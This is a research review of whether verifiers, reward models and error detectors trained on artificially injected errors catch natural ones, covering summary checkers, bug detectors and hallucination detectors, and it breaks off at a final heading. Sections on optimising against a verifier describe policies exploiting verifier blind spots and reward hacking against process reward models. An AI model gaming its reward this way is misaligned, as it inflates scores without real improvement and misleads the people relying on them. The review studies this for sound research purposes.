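A model that detects the signature left by the injection scores better in training than one that checks the work. It also scores better on held-out injected pairs, although it does no better than chance on natural pairs.

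The best verifier on injected pairs both reads the signature and checks for the error, but training may not reach it. Learning to check lowers the loss by 0.485 for a model that has learned neither skill, but by only 0.024 for one that already reads the signature, because only one pair in twenty still needs checking. If the signature is easier to learn, the model learns it early and then has little training pressure to learn anything else.

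The order reverses when the signature is rarer. With ties split evenly, a verifier that catches a share $s$ of pairs scores $(1+s)/2$, so in this example training would favor checking if the signature appeared in fewer than 70% of the negatives. Edits by language models often have obvious signatures. According to *Euston* (2026), which trains models to verify mathematical claims, corruptions from loosely worded prompts are often so crude that a surface rule can spot them, or so aggressive that the statement becomes malformed instead of false. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) prompted models to insert errors, and the models often admitted the mistake in the text or produced errors that looked unnatural.

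### Injected errors tend to be improbable

Even after careful editing, an injected error can stand out because a language model would have been unlikely to make it. A language model samples each token according to its probability, so its own mistakes are mostly ones that were probable under the model.

Suppose a model at some step gives 60% probability to the correct number, 30% to one wrong number, and 0.1% to each of a hundred other wrong numbers. When the model makes a mistake, it writes the 30% number three times out of four. A program that picks one of the 101 wrong numbers at random will almost always pick one that the model gave 0.1%.

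A reward model starts out as a language model, so it can probably already detect surprising words. Learning to score them low takes much less training than learning to check a calculation. But this clue largely disappears on natural errors. A verifier closely related to the model that wrote the answer may give the mistake just as high a probability as that model did. Wu and colleagues saw a version of this when they fine-tuned small models to notice and correct mistakes in their own working. After flagging a mistake, a model often wrote the same wrong step again, even when they varied the randomness of its sampling. They take this as a sign that the model still gave that step the highest probability.

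The asymmetry is a tendency with many exceptions. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports how confident three diffusion language models were in each token of deliberately corrupted programs. Such models use the rest of the program to judge each token. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average confidence was 0.11, 0.24 and 0.58 lower for wrong tokens than for correct ones. But even in the model with the widest gap, the token with the lowest confidence was an error in only 9.4% of cases.

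Fluent insertions can even make a text more probable. For *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection* (2025), GPT-4o inserted made-up information into summaries of long documents. The summaries' average perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model, fell from 18.52 to 18.26. The researchers took this as evidence of good quality. But an average over a whole summary can hide an improbable name or number, and text that is slightly too smooth could also reveal the edit.

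Natural errors are not always probable either. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) describes earlier machine translation researchers who argued that synthetic errors differ fundamentally from real hallucinations. They also found that the translation model's own probability for its output often detected real hallucinations about as well as more elaborate measures. So translation models, at least, tend to assign lower probability to their hallucinations. The difference in probability between injected and natural errors is probably largest for single swapped words or digits, and smallest for whole sentences written by a strong model.

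### Three gaps between injected and natural errors

Injected errors can differ from natural ones in type, context and frequency, even when they carry no signature of the injection. These gaps have different consequences, and some are much easier to close than others.

Some natural errors are of types the injector never produces, such as the misread questions that fell outside RISE's five types. A verifier trained on altered numbers may still catch a misreading, but only by using abilities it already had or abilities that carry over from checking numbers.

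An injector can also produce the right types of error in the wrong contexts. Many injectors choose a step at random, so they put miscalculations into sums like $4 \times 3$, which no current model gets wrong. A model is more likely to slip on a long multiplication with several carries. A tally by type would count both as calculation errors and show a perfect match. But the verifier would be trained on steps it can easily compute, then tested on steps it can't reliably compute either. This gap can persist even when the injected errors match the natural ones almost word for word. Wu and colleagues' injector could reproduce nearly all of their models' own multiplication mistakes, yet most of the models recognised far fewer of their own mistakes than of the injected ones.

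The proportion of errors in the training data can also differ from the proportion in actual use. Suppose half the steps in a PRM's training data are wrong, and a step has features that are four times as common among wrong steps as among correct ones. The PRM should rate that step as 80% likely to be wrong. If only one step in twenty is wrong in actual use, the right figure is 17%, so the PRM would raise far too many false alarms. Similarly, a critic trained only on answers with a planted error isn't trained to approve a correct one.

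Natural data have this problem too. In PRM800K, most of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the full solutions are. Agrawal and colleagues say PRMs tend to accept plausible wrong steps because of the surplus of correct ones. Proportions are the easiest of the three gaps to fix. Subtracting a constant from the model's log-odds corrects the error, and the pairwise loss avoids it because every pair contains one answer of each kind. Matching real proportions may not be the right goal, though. *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think* (2022), on learning from real data and artificial counterexamples, treats the type and number of counterexamples as separate choices and questions the common view that the best counterexamples are indistinguishable from real data.

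### Do minimal edits teach the intended feature?

Researchers in natural language processing studied this question before reward models became common. Their classifiers often relied on irrelevant words. For example, a model that judges film reviews might learn that "horror" goes with bad reviews. To counter this, they built counterfactually augmented data, in which people edit a text just enough to change its correct label, such as from positive to negative. The irrelevant words stay the same while the label changes, so the classifier should learn to ignore them. Injecting an error into a correct answer applies the same idea, with "correct" and "incorrect" as the labels.

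Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, describe a procedure for revising texts that forbids any edit not needed to change the label. Models trained on the original and revised texts together relied less on irrelevant words and did better on texts from other domains. To explain this, they propose that random noise in the words that matter should hurt a model in every domain, while noise in the other words should help it in new domains. They suggest testing whether a method has found the words that matter by scrambling those words and measuring how the model's performance changes.

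*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports less favourable results on a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Adding edited examples to a small training set improved results on data from other domains, but no more than adding a similar number of ordinary new examples. In some cases, the edited data made models less robust on difficult test items. The paper concludes that targeted edits have no obvious advantage for training if they take as long to write as new examples, although they remain useful for finding gaps in test sets.

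A likely reason is that editors change only some of the features that matter. A negation, a different quantity, a replaced word or a deleted phrase can each stop one sentence from following from another, but an editor who is told to change little usually picks one. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) uses a mathematical argument and experiments to show that these incomplete edits can hurt generalisation. The features that the editor left alone now appear equally often under both labels, so the classifier learns to discount them along with the irrelevant words. *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) calls this effect myopia, meaning that the model focuses too narrowly on the features that editors changed.

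The cancellation that removes tone and layout from an edited pair also removes real signs of error that the injector never touches. If an injector changes only numbers, both solutions in every pair describe the school as giving pens away, so a model can't learn from the pairs to compare those words with the question. In a preference pair the untouched signs cancel, but a PRM that labels each step separately may learn to discount them, as the classifiers did. Leaving an error type out of the injected errors could then make a verifier worse at catching that type than it was before training. This is still a prediction for PRMs, because the studies of edited data concern classifiers for short texts.

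Larger edits may help. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) argues that minimal edits lead to simplistic changes, and uses a language model to write looser counterfactuals that resemble the original but vary more. Training on these improved sentiment classification within and outside the original domain, and in some settings worked better than training on counterfactuals written by people. But looser edits give up some of the control that made minimal pairs attractive, because more features differ between the two texts.

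Edits can also change an answer's surface while keeping its substance. *DynaCF* (2026) uses such edits to test what a reward model relies on. It rewrites the chosen answer with a different format, length or tone, keeps the rejected answer fixed, and measures how far the score gap moves and whether the preference flips. If a correct solution scores below the same wrong one after being reworded, the reward model was relying on wording.

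### Optimising against a blind spot

A verifier's blind spot matters more once a system selects or trains on its scores. Suppose half of a model's samples are correct, and 20% of the wrong ones misread the question. The verifier accepts all of the misreadings but only 5% of the other wrong samples, so it accepts 24% of wrong samples overall. By the earlier limit on best-of-n, the selected answer is then correct at most 81% of the time, however many samples the model generates. Misreadings rise from 20% of all wrong samples to 83% of the wrong samples the verifier accepts.

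A verifier that only detects injection signatures gives every sampled answer the same score, because none contains a signature, so best-of-n amounts to picking one at random. If the signature is surprise, the verifier instead picks the answer least surprising to the model. That may help on problems the model usually gets right, but on those it usually gets wrong, the verifier will tend to pick the typical mistake.

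Reinforcement learning can do more damage, because it changes what the model writes. A common version maximises the reward minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. As Agrawal and colleagues point out, the best policy is then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The exponential can sharply increase the share of overrated answers. With $\beta = 0.25$, if one type of wrong answer scores 2 points higher than everything else, its odds grow by a factor of $e^8$, or about 3,000. An error that originally appeared in 1% of the model's answers would then appear in 97% of them. With best-of-4, the four samples would rarely have included that error.

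Random verifier errors are far less harmful. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on programming problems and sometimes inverted the test results for a whole group of its attempts at one problem. With up to 20% of groups inverted, the model stayed within about one percentage point of one trained on clean results, though the loss could be larger given the uncertainty in their estimate. Inverting a group reverses its update, so with a 20% chance of inversion the average update keeps its direction and 60% of its size. Plesner and colleagues note that such experiments do not model persistent blind spots. A blind spot gives the same undeserved reward each time, so more training doesn't average it out.

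*When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (Xin, 2026) cites a study by Egashira and colleagues which found that systematic verifier errors can make training stall or collapse, whatever the overall error rate. Verifiers trained on natural errors also have blind spots. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) found that a process reward model (PRM) trained on labelled data was prone to rapid reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without improving its answers. Reward hacking was less frequent and less severe with a PRM trained without labels, using a language model's own judgements. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier research, describes a case in which 43% of a policy's reward gain against a PRM disappeared after its answers were reworded. Presumably the policy had largely learned a style that the PRM scored highly.

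### Does a capable model need the shortcut?

A strong model may have no use for signatures, because it finds real checking easy. In the worked case, if checking succeeds on 99% of pairs instead of 70%, the checker scores 99.5% on injected pairs and beats the signature reader's 97.5%. The checker scores higher whenever checking succeeds more often than the signature appears. A strong model may also have learned to recognise mistakes before this training begins, which leaves it little to learn except which score to attach to them.

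Xin offers some direct evidence that models can ignore an available signature. The study used a large set of multiple-choice questions in which the correct option is a passage of real text and a language model wrote the wrong ones. A classifier that saw only surface statistics, such as the share of rare words, ranked a correct option above a wrong one 56.2% of the time. Xin trained one small model on these questions and another on a version in which all the options had been rewritten in the same way, then measured how much accuracy each model lost when one wrong option was restored to its original wording. The model trained on the original questions lost 2.1 points and the other lost 2.7, so there was no sign that the first had learned to use the surface differences.

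This is weak support, however. Training lasted 60 steps with one run per model, and the models answered between 19% and 30% of the questions correctly, when guessing would give 25%. The signature was also faint. In terms of the worked case, a score of 56.2% corresponds to a signature in about 12% of the negatives, too few to make a model with any ability to check rely on the signature instead.

The reply also assumes that injected and natural errors are equally easy to check. Natural errors may be harder, because they are concentrated where models have difficulty. As models improve, they stop making the easy mistakes and their remaining errors are in harder material, but a random injector doesn't shift its errors in the same way. The stronger the verifier, the more easily it can find the injected errors by real checking, and the less that success shows about whether it can find the natural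 errors that remain.

Wu and colleagues tested models on small Sudoku puzzles, which are much easier to check than to solve because you can find an illegal move by looking at its row, column and box. Even so, one model, Qwen2.5, recognised 94% of the injected errors but only 8% of the errors made by a model trained on error-free solutions. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and some of the errors were harder to spot because they were moves that broke no rule but did not yet follow from the board.

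Size alone doesn't remove shortcuts either. *Checking the Checkers* cites tests in which answers consisting of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase fooled language models acting as judges. Two large open models, Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, accepted such answers 80.6% and 66.8% of the time, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. The low rate for o1 fits the view that better reasoning helps. All four models are old by now, and none had trained on injected errors for these tests, so the figures show only that capable judges can respond to superficial cues.

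## Did earlier detectors trained on injected errors work on real summaries and real code?

Summary checkers and bug detectors that scored above 90% on errors from the injector they were trained on did much worse on real summaries and programs, where nobody had planted the errors. On one kind of summary, the checkers did little better than guessing.

### FactCC on real summaries

Kryściński and colleagues built their summary checker, FactCC, by training BERT, a small language model from 2018, on 1,003,355 examples. They generated these with rules for swapping words and negating statements, and about half contained an error.

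FactCC's developers tested it on 503 sentences from summaries written by ten different systems. They labelled the sentences themselves because hired annotators disagreed too often. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on consistent and inconsistent sentences, so guessing gives 50%. FactCC reached 74%. BERT models trained on two large human-made datasets, one for logical entailment and one for fact-checking, reached about 52%. On this test, training on errors injected into news text therefore worked far better than training on human-made examples from other kinds of text.

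*Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summaries Using Entity Retrieval* (2022) reports that FactCC's F1 score was 0.51 on a test set of 62 inconsistent and 441 consistent sentences. F1 combines precision, the share of a detector's warnings that are right, with recall, the share of errors it catches. Together, the 74% and the F1 score imply that FactCC caught about 36 of the 62 errors and raised about 43 false alarms, so fewer than half of its warnings were right despite the 74% score.

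Most of FactCC's mistakes involved violations of common sense. People spot these easily, but Kryściński and colleagues found them hard to express as rules for injecting errors. FactCC also couldn't catch errors that depend on several summary sentences, such as events in the wrong order, because it checked one sentence at a time.

*Falsesum* (2022), which presents a later method of generating false summaries, notes that FactCC did well only on easier test sets, where summaries that copy the article tend to be right and those that reword it tend to be wrong. A detector can score well on such a test set by measuring how many words the summary shares with the article.

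### Comparing injected errors with the errors of summarisers

Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, compared injected errors with natural ones on two collections of news articles with reference summaries. The summaries in CNN/Daily Mail stay close to the article's wording. XSum uses the first sentence of a BBC article as its summary, which heavily rewords and condenses the rest.

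Goyal and Durrett made training data both by applying the FactCC rules and by having a paraphrasing model rewrite reference summaries. For the second method, they took the model's tenth-best attempt, which was more likely than the best to contain a mistake, and marked the new information in it as wrong. They expected these errors to look more like those of a real summariser because a language model had made them.

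They then sorted errors by hand. On XSum, about 60% of the errors made by BART, a leading summarisation model at the time, added something that wasn't in the article. On CNN/Daily Mail, only 14% of the summaries had any error, and most of the errors came from shortening or merging sentences. One summary said two boys were in critical condition in the U.S. Virgin Islands, when they were in hospital after a trip there. The rules produced very few errors of this kind, and their errors about events came almost entirely from swapped pronouns.

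Goyal and Durrett trained three detectors on each kind of data. One classifies the whole sentence, and the other two judge each grammatical link between two words. The table gives the range of balanced accuracy across the three.

| Training data | New injected errors, same method | Real CNN/Daily Mail summaries | Real XSum summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC rules | 94–96% | 72–77% | 51–54% |
| Tenth-best paraphrases | 91–98% | 64–72% | 52–54% |
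| 2,000 human-labelled XSum examples | not applicable | 55.9% at best | 66–79% |

Detectors trained on paraphrase errors did slightly worse than those trained on rule-based errors on CNN/Daily Mail and no better on XSum, so having a language model make the errors was not enough. Paraphrasers probably make different errors from summarisers, since they rewrite one sentence rather than condense a whole article.

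Accuracy on injected errors also didn't show when to stop training. It rose steadily while accuracy on real CNN/Daily Mail summaries fluctuated. Goyal and Durrett chose the stopping point with a human-labelled validation set, so the figures of around 75% on CNN/Daily Mail depend on some labelled natural errors.

Incorrect labels may explain part of the failure on XSum. Earlier researchers had found that about 75% of XSum's reference summaries were unreliable, but both methods treat the references as correct. A detector trained this way may learn to accept unsupported additions, which are the most common natural errors on XSum. The experiment doesn't show whether the near-chance results come from unreliable references, unrealistic injected errors, or both.

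Human labels helped a great deal on XSum. The best detector, trained on 2,000 examples with labels showing which words were wrong, reached 78.7%. The detector trained only on whether the whole sentence was wrong reached 65.6%, so much of the gain came from knowing where the error was. Injection provides these locations without human labeling, but on XSum this didn't make up for injecting the wrong kinds of errors.

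Training on natural errors from one domain didn't make detectors work well in another, however. The best detector trained on human-labelled XSum summaries scored only 55.9% on CNN/Daily Mail, about 20 points below detectors trained on injected CNN/Daily Mail errors. Detectors transferred much better between summarisers. For each of four summarisers trained on XSum, Goyal and Durrett compared a detector trained on some of that model's summaries with one trained only on other models' summaries. The scores were similar, at 76–85% and 74–85% respectively. The summariser's training data apparently mattered more than the choice of model.

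### Bugs that nobody planted

*On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) studies three kinds of bug in Python code: a wrong variable, a wrong operator such as `==` in place of `in`, and two function arguments in the wrong order. In a typical wrong-variable bug, a condition that should check both horizontal and vertical distance checks the horizontal distance twice. The code still runs, so the mistake is easy to overlook.

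Earlier detectors were more than 90% accurate on injected bugs, but fewer than 10% of their warnings were right when researchers ran them on whole software projects. To find the cause, He and colleagues trained a detector for wrong variables on equal numbers of correct functions and functions with injected bugs, and built three test sets, changing one thing at a time.

| Test set | Buggy functions | Correct functions | Result |
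|---|---|---|---|
| I | 336 with injected bugs | 336 | Nearly perfect |
| II | 336 with real bugs | 336 | Recall 56 points lower, precision 7 points lower |
| III | The same 336 | 61,539 | Precision of 3% |

The first and second sets differ only in whether the bugs are injected or real, and the detector lost more than half its ability to find bugs between them. The third set adds only correct code, so comparing it with the second isolates the effect of how often errors occur, the last of the three gaps described earlier.

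Precision barely changed on the second test set because half of its functions were buggy. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of correct functions, a drop in recall from 91% to 35% lowers its precision on a balanced set only from 95% to 88%. A balanced test can therefore make a detector's warnings look trustworthy even when it misses most bugs.

### Why rare errors ruin precision

Let $\pi$ be the share of functions that contain a bug, $R$ the detector's recall and $f$ the share of correct functions that it wrongly flags. Its precision is

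$$\frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi) f}.$$

A detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, run on 2,000 functions of which half are buggy, would catch 900 bugs and raise 50 false alarms, so about 95% of its warnings would be right. He et al. cite an estimate that only about one program in 2,000 is buggy in practice. At that rate, the same detector would have a 90% chance of catching the one buggy function and would raise about 100 false alarms, so under 1% of its warnings would be right. For half its warnings to be right at this lower bug rate, it would have to flag fewer than one in 2,200 correct functions.

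In He and colleagues' third test set, a detector trained only on injected bugs found 119 of the 336 real ones and wrongly flagged about 3,350 correct functions. A programmer would have had to read about 29 warnings to find each bug, even though the false-alarm rate was 5.4%, which would look respectable on a test with equal numbers of buggy and correct functions.

A PRM or a critic has the same base-rate problem whenever most of its input is correct, even if it was trained only on natural errors.

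### Injected bugs first, real bugs second

He et al. extracted a few hundred real bugs of each kind from the change histories of public projects. This was too few to train a detector from scratch, so they trained in two phases.

In the first phase, the detector trains on about 150,000 correct functions for each kind of bug, and a copy of each function with an injected bug. Besides the usual loss for classifying, locating and repairing the bug, an extra term pushes apart the detector's internal representations of a function and its buggy copy. Without this term, the detector sometimes had trouble distinguishing two programs that differed by a single word.

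In the second phase, the detector trains on 469 to 872 real bugs and 73,000 to 119,000 correct functions. Because almost all of the code is correct, the detector could easily learn to approve everything. To prevent this, He and colleagues use a focal loss, which multiplies the ordinary loss on each function by $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability the detector assigns to the right label. If the detector already gives the right label 90% probability, the loss on that function falls to a hundredth of its ordinary value, so training concentrates on the functions the detector gets wrong or is unsure about.

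They compared the full method with versions that each changed one phase. Each cell gives precision, then recall, on real bugs mixed with realistic amounts of correct code.

| Training | Wrong variable | Wrong operator | Swapped arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected bugs only | 3% / 35% | 10% / 49% | 1% / 40% |
| Real bugs only | 0% / 0% | 48% / 26% | 0% / 0% |
| Both, mixed in one phase | 6% / 24% | 13% / 42% | 2% / 33% |
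| Injected, then injected bugs at realistic rarity | 36% / 6% | 27% / 6% | 44% / 8% |
| Injected, then real bugs at realistic rarity | 65% / 14% | 52% / 44% | 74% / 6% |

Trained on real bugs alone, the detector found no wrong variables and no swapped arguments. It needed the injected bugs to learn to recognize these errors. Training on real and injected bugs together in one phase didn't work either, because the injected bugs outnumbered the real ones by more than a hundred to one.

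The fourth row shows the effect of a second phase with the realistic share of correct code but injected bugs. For wrong-variable bugs, this phase raised precision from 3% to 36% and cut recall from 35% to 6%. Replacing those few hundred injected bugs with real ones nearly doubled precision and more than doubled recall. Correct code alone can thus teach a detector to raise fewer false alarms, but the detector also needs examples of real errors to stay useful.

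Still, the final detector misses 86% of the wrong variables, partly because of its threshold for raising a warning. For wrong variables and wrong operators, its average precision, which summarises performance over all possible thresholds, was three to four times as high as after training on injected bugs alone or on the mixture. For swapped arguments, He and colleagues found no clear advantage, and most of the apparent improvement came from raising fewer warnings.

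Learning which bugs to inject didn't remove the need for real bugs. He et al. also tried BugLab, in which one model learns to choose bugs for training while another learns to detect them. A detector of a different design, trained only on wrong-variable bugs from BugLab, had a recall of 51% and a precision of 1%. After a second training phase with real bugs, it raised three warnings on the whole test set, two of them correct. The same procedure worked much better for wrong-operator bugs, reaching a precision of 52% and a recall of 32%.

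He and colleagues ran their detector on the latest versions of more than a thousand public projects not used for training, and inspected 100 warnings of each kind. Of the warnings about wrong variables, 50 were bugs, 10 were flaws in code quality, such as unused variables, and 40 were false alarms. Of the warnings about operators, only 6 were bugs and 80 were departures from Python conventions. The detector flagged these departures because programmers' corrections of them had counted as bugs in the training data. Of the warnings about swapped arguments, 80 were false alarms, far more than the test set had suggested. Most of these involved project-specific functions that the detector had never seen.

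If wrong-variable bugs occurred at the estimated rate of one in 2,000, the detector's recall and false-alarm rate on the test set would give a precision of about 14%. The results in these projects were better, so such bugs were probably more common there. In the test set, about one function in 184 is buggy, so precision would be lower wherever bugs are rarer than that.

### Hallucination detectors trained on generated errors

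Researchers now ask the same question about hallucinations, statements by a language model that are false or that its sources don't support. The question came up early in machine translation. *Fact over Fiction* describes how Zhou and colleagues (2021) corrupted good sentences and had a language model reconstruct them, which produced fluent sentences with the wrong meaning and a label for every word. But small corruptions of a good sentence are unlikely to produce some of the real hallucinations that Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) describe, such as translations that repeat themselves or have lost part or all of their connection to the source.

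Newer methods of injecting errors draw on better evidence about what models get wrong. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, first measured which words language models most often get wrong in factual text, and found numbers and dates near the top. They then built about 43,000 pairs of correct and corrupted texts and agent trajectories in English and Chinese. They had several models write the errors and kept only examples that several models rated highly. Models trained on these pairs learned to recognise particular patterns of hallucination, but this skill didn't transfer reliably to other data. Basing injected errors on observed ones may get their types right, but the errors can still appear in the wrong contexts.

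Detectors transfer poorly even between two sets of generated errors. *Teaching with Lies* (2025) trained detectors on preference pairs whose rejected answers were synthetic. A detector trained on MedHallu, a set of medical questions, was 78% accurate there and 59% accurate on HaluEval, a general set. One trained on HaluEval was 79% accurate there and 64% accurate on MedHallu. Training on both sets gave good results on each. Because the sets differ in both subject and injector, the drop doesn't show how much each detector relied on traces left by the injector that made its training errors.

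Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHACE*, found such traces in their own data. Their dataset covers errors that a model makes after it calls a tool and receives a correct result. One type of injected error is an offer to do something the model has no tool for, such as booking a hotel. In the first version, 99% of these answers ended with a sentence that began "Would you like". A detector could have identified the error from those three words without looking at the list of tools.

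Two other types of error were recognizable by length, because answers with unsupported additions were longer than correct ones and answers that left something out were shorter. Ivanov and colleagues fixed this by keeping the wrong answer word for word and changing its context. For an answer with an unsupported claim, they added the missing fact to the tool's output, which made the same answer correct. The dataset then contains identical answers with opposite labels, so a detector has to compare them with the tool's output. They also reworded the telltale offers and added correct examples in which the model does have the tool it mentions.

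The researchers found these traces by inspecting their data. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends two routine checks that would catch many of them: comparing every detector with a naive classifier that sees only simple features of the training data, and testing it on a different dataset from the one it was trained on.

Datasets of natural or nearly natural errors still differ in how often errors occur. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of hallucination benchmarks, places a semi-natural category between injected and natural errors. In one such dataset, PsiloQA, the model has to answer without the text it needs, so it makes things up by itself. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) reports that 96% of PsiloQA's training examples contain a hallucination, and that a detector trained on them finds too many in ordinary answers.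 In contrast, hallucinations are uncommon in the summaries in RAGTruth, a dataset of natural errors, and a detector trained on it predicts low rates whatever summaries it sees.

### Two cases of good transfer

*HalluGen* (2025) concerns programs that restore degraded images and sometimes invent details. A simple detector trained only on 4,350 generated images achieved an AUC of 0.73 on the output of real restoration programs. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen faulty image above a sound one, so 0.5 is guessing. On new generated images, the detector scored 0.91 for invented details that conflict with the degraded input and 0.77 for those compatible with it. The drop from 0.77 on the harder generated errors to 0.73 on real output is much smaller than the drop in the XSum experiments.

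The most encouraging result for text comes from Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026), whose *HalluPeer* studies false claims in peer reviews of scientific papers, such as a complaint that a paper lacks an experiment it contains. They had a language model introduce errors into human-written reviews from two machine-learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, by editing single sentences. Their instructions covered many detailed error types and required each edit to suit the sentence's role, so a changed number would go into a comment on the experiments, not one on the writing.

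People wrote the original sentences and a language model wrote the false ones, so the detectors could have learned to spot the model's writing instead of the errors. Lin and colleagues tested their detectors on errors from two other language models, and F1 scores changed by only one or two points on average. The detectors are therefore unlikely to rely on the quirks of one model, but they could still have learned to recognise machine-written text in general.

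The better test used real reviews. Two experts read 1,161 NeurIPS reviews alongside the papers and found 20 (1.7%) that made false claims. Lin and colleagues compared detectors trained on errors injected into ICLR reviews with the same models given only instructions, and with Claude Opus 4.7, a general model from Anthropic, also given only instructions. The counts of false alarms are approximate.

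| Detector | False reviews found, of 20 | False alarms, of 1,141 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions only | 14 | 388 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on injected errors | 16 | 264 |
| Qwen3-32B, instructions only | 19 | 337 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on injected errors | 20 | 252 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, instructions only | 17 | 3 |

Both Qwen models improved on both measures, so the training did more than change how often they flag errors. But the larger model already found 19 of the 20 errors without the training, so its gain in recall comes from a single review. Twenty cases are also too few to estimate the true recall precisely, since a detector that catches 90% of such errors would find all 20 about one time in eight.

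The main benefit was fewer false alarms, but even the better trained detector flagged 22% of the sound reviews. On the injected NeurIPS test set, its precision and recall imply a false alarm rate of about 13%. One likely reason for the difference is that Lin and colleagues injected errors only into reviews that agreed with the paper's final assessment, so the clean reviews in their data were more orderly than reviews usually are. Some false alarms also came from reviewers repeating the paper's own exaggerated claims.

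Because real errors were so rare, only 20 of the trained detector's 272 warnings (7%) were right. On a balanced test, the same detection and false-alarm rates would have made 82% of its warnings right. A separate check of 200 of its warnings, from a larger set of NeurIPS reviews, confirmed 11 errors. Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger general model with no special training, missed three of the false reviews, but about 85% of its warnings were right. Lin and colleagues suggest using their detector as a first filter to narrow the 1,161 reviews to 272, which a person or a stronger model would then check.

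## If injected errors match a model's own errors, does detection carry over?

The summary checkers and bug detectors were trained on errors unlike the ones they later had to detect. Wu and colleagues tested closer imitation as a remedy by copying the mistakes of three small language models, but even a close match did not solve the problem.

The goal was to train a model to correct itself as it works, without reinforcement learning. The idea came from a self-driving car that had learned only from perfect driving and gradually drifted onto the lane boundary. Its developers fixed this by adding artificial displacements to the training data and teaching the car to steer back.

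### Training a model to notice its own slips

The three models were Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B, and each learned two tasks. The first was multiplying two four-digit numbers, which takes four partial products and three additions. The second was Sudoku on a 4×4 grid, where each move fills a cell with the only digit that can still go there.

Wu and colleagues trained two versions of each model for each task. The clean version saw only correct solutions. For the error-trained version, 20% of the solutions contained one to four injected errors at random steps. Each error was followed by the line "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step. They trained the model to predict the admission and the correction but not the wrong step, so that it would not learn to make errors.

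Wu and colleagues designed the multiplication errors after reading mistakes made by clean versions of Qwen and of a fourth model, Gemma-2-2B. They wrote six rules and tuned the frequencies to give Gemma-2-2B the best final accuracy.

| Change to the result of a step | Additions | Other steps |
|---|---|---|
| Treat a column that sums to 9 as 10, or the reverse | 50% | never |
| Replace two neighbouring digits at random | 20% | 40% |
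| Replace one digit at random | 12.5% | 25% |
| Replace one digit with another at most 2 away | 12.5% | 25% |
| Add a random number from −10 to 10 | 2.5% | 5% |
| Add a random number from −100 to 100 | 2.5% | 5% |

For example, 9872 + 86380 is 96252. The leftmost column sums to 9, and the first rule turns it into 10, which gives 106252. No other column qualifies, so the injector produces this wrong answer half the time.

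In Sudoku, half the injected errors were illegal moves and half were moves that the board did not yet force. When Wu and colleagues injected only illegal moves, the models didn't learn to correct their errors.

Wu and colleagues also tried prompting a language model to write the errors, with the unconvincing results described earlier. Better examples in the prompt might have helped, but writing them began to resemble building an injector by hand. They still think prompted models may be the only practical injectors for more complicated reasoning.

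### Measuring the match

Wu and colleagues collected 100 multiplication solutions in which the clean version had made a mistake. They cut each one off just before the first wrong step, drew 10,000 wrong steps from the injector and checked whether any was identical to the model's own. At least one matched in 95.3% of cases for Qwen, 96.0% for Llama and 99.0% for Gemma.

This measure, called coverage, is lenient. An error that the injector produces once in 3,300 attempts has a 95% chance of appearing among 10,000 draws. At the frequencies in the table, 10,000 draws would include nearly every answer that differs from the correct one in a single digit or in two neighbouring digits. High coverage therefore mostly shows that the models' slips were small, not that the injector made each slip about as often as the models did.

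A stricter measure is the probability that the injector produces the model's exact error. This probability was above 15% in about 70% of Qwen's cases and 30% of Gemma's. Only the carry rule can put that much probability on one wrong number, because the other rules spread it over dozens or hundreds of numbers. As a result, almost all of the closest matches were carrying mistakes in addition. Wu and colleagues report no such measurements for Sudoku.

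### Recognition of injected and natural errors

For the main test, Wu and colleagues cut solutions off immediately after the first wrong step and had the error-trained model continue them. The model counted as recognising the error if its next line was the admission, and as correcting it if the step after that was right. The errors came either from the injector or from the clean version of the same model.

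| Measure | Injected errors | Clean version's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Sudoku: recognised | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma, multiplication: recognised | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, multiplication: recognised | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen, multiplication: corrected | 99% | 40% |

Recognition also fell sharply in the three combinations of model and task other than Qwen on multiplication. Qwen kept most of its recognition on multiplication but still failed to correct 60% of the errors, and in a quarter of those failures it repeated the original mistake.

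Wu and colleagues didn't count false alarms in these figures, so a model that often interrupted correct work would have scored no worse. They also looked for the admission only on the next line, although at least one solution shows a model noticing an error much later.

The training did little to improve final answers. Multiplication accuracy rose by less than five points for every model. Sudoku accuracy rose by roughly ten points for Qwen and Llama and not at all for Gemma. The Sudoku gains may have little to do with self-correction. If Qwen detects only 8% of the errors its clean version makes, fixing every error it detects would add at most 8 points, even if the clean version had failed every puzzle. The training may have led Qwen to make fewer wrong moves, or Qwen may detect more errors in its own solutions than in those of the clean version.

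### Why close copies were not enough

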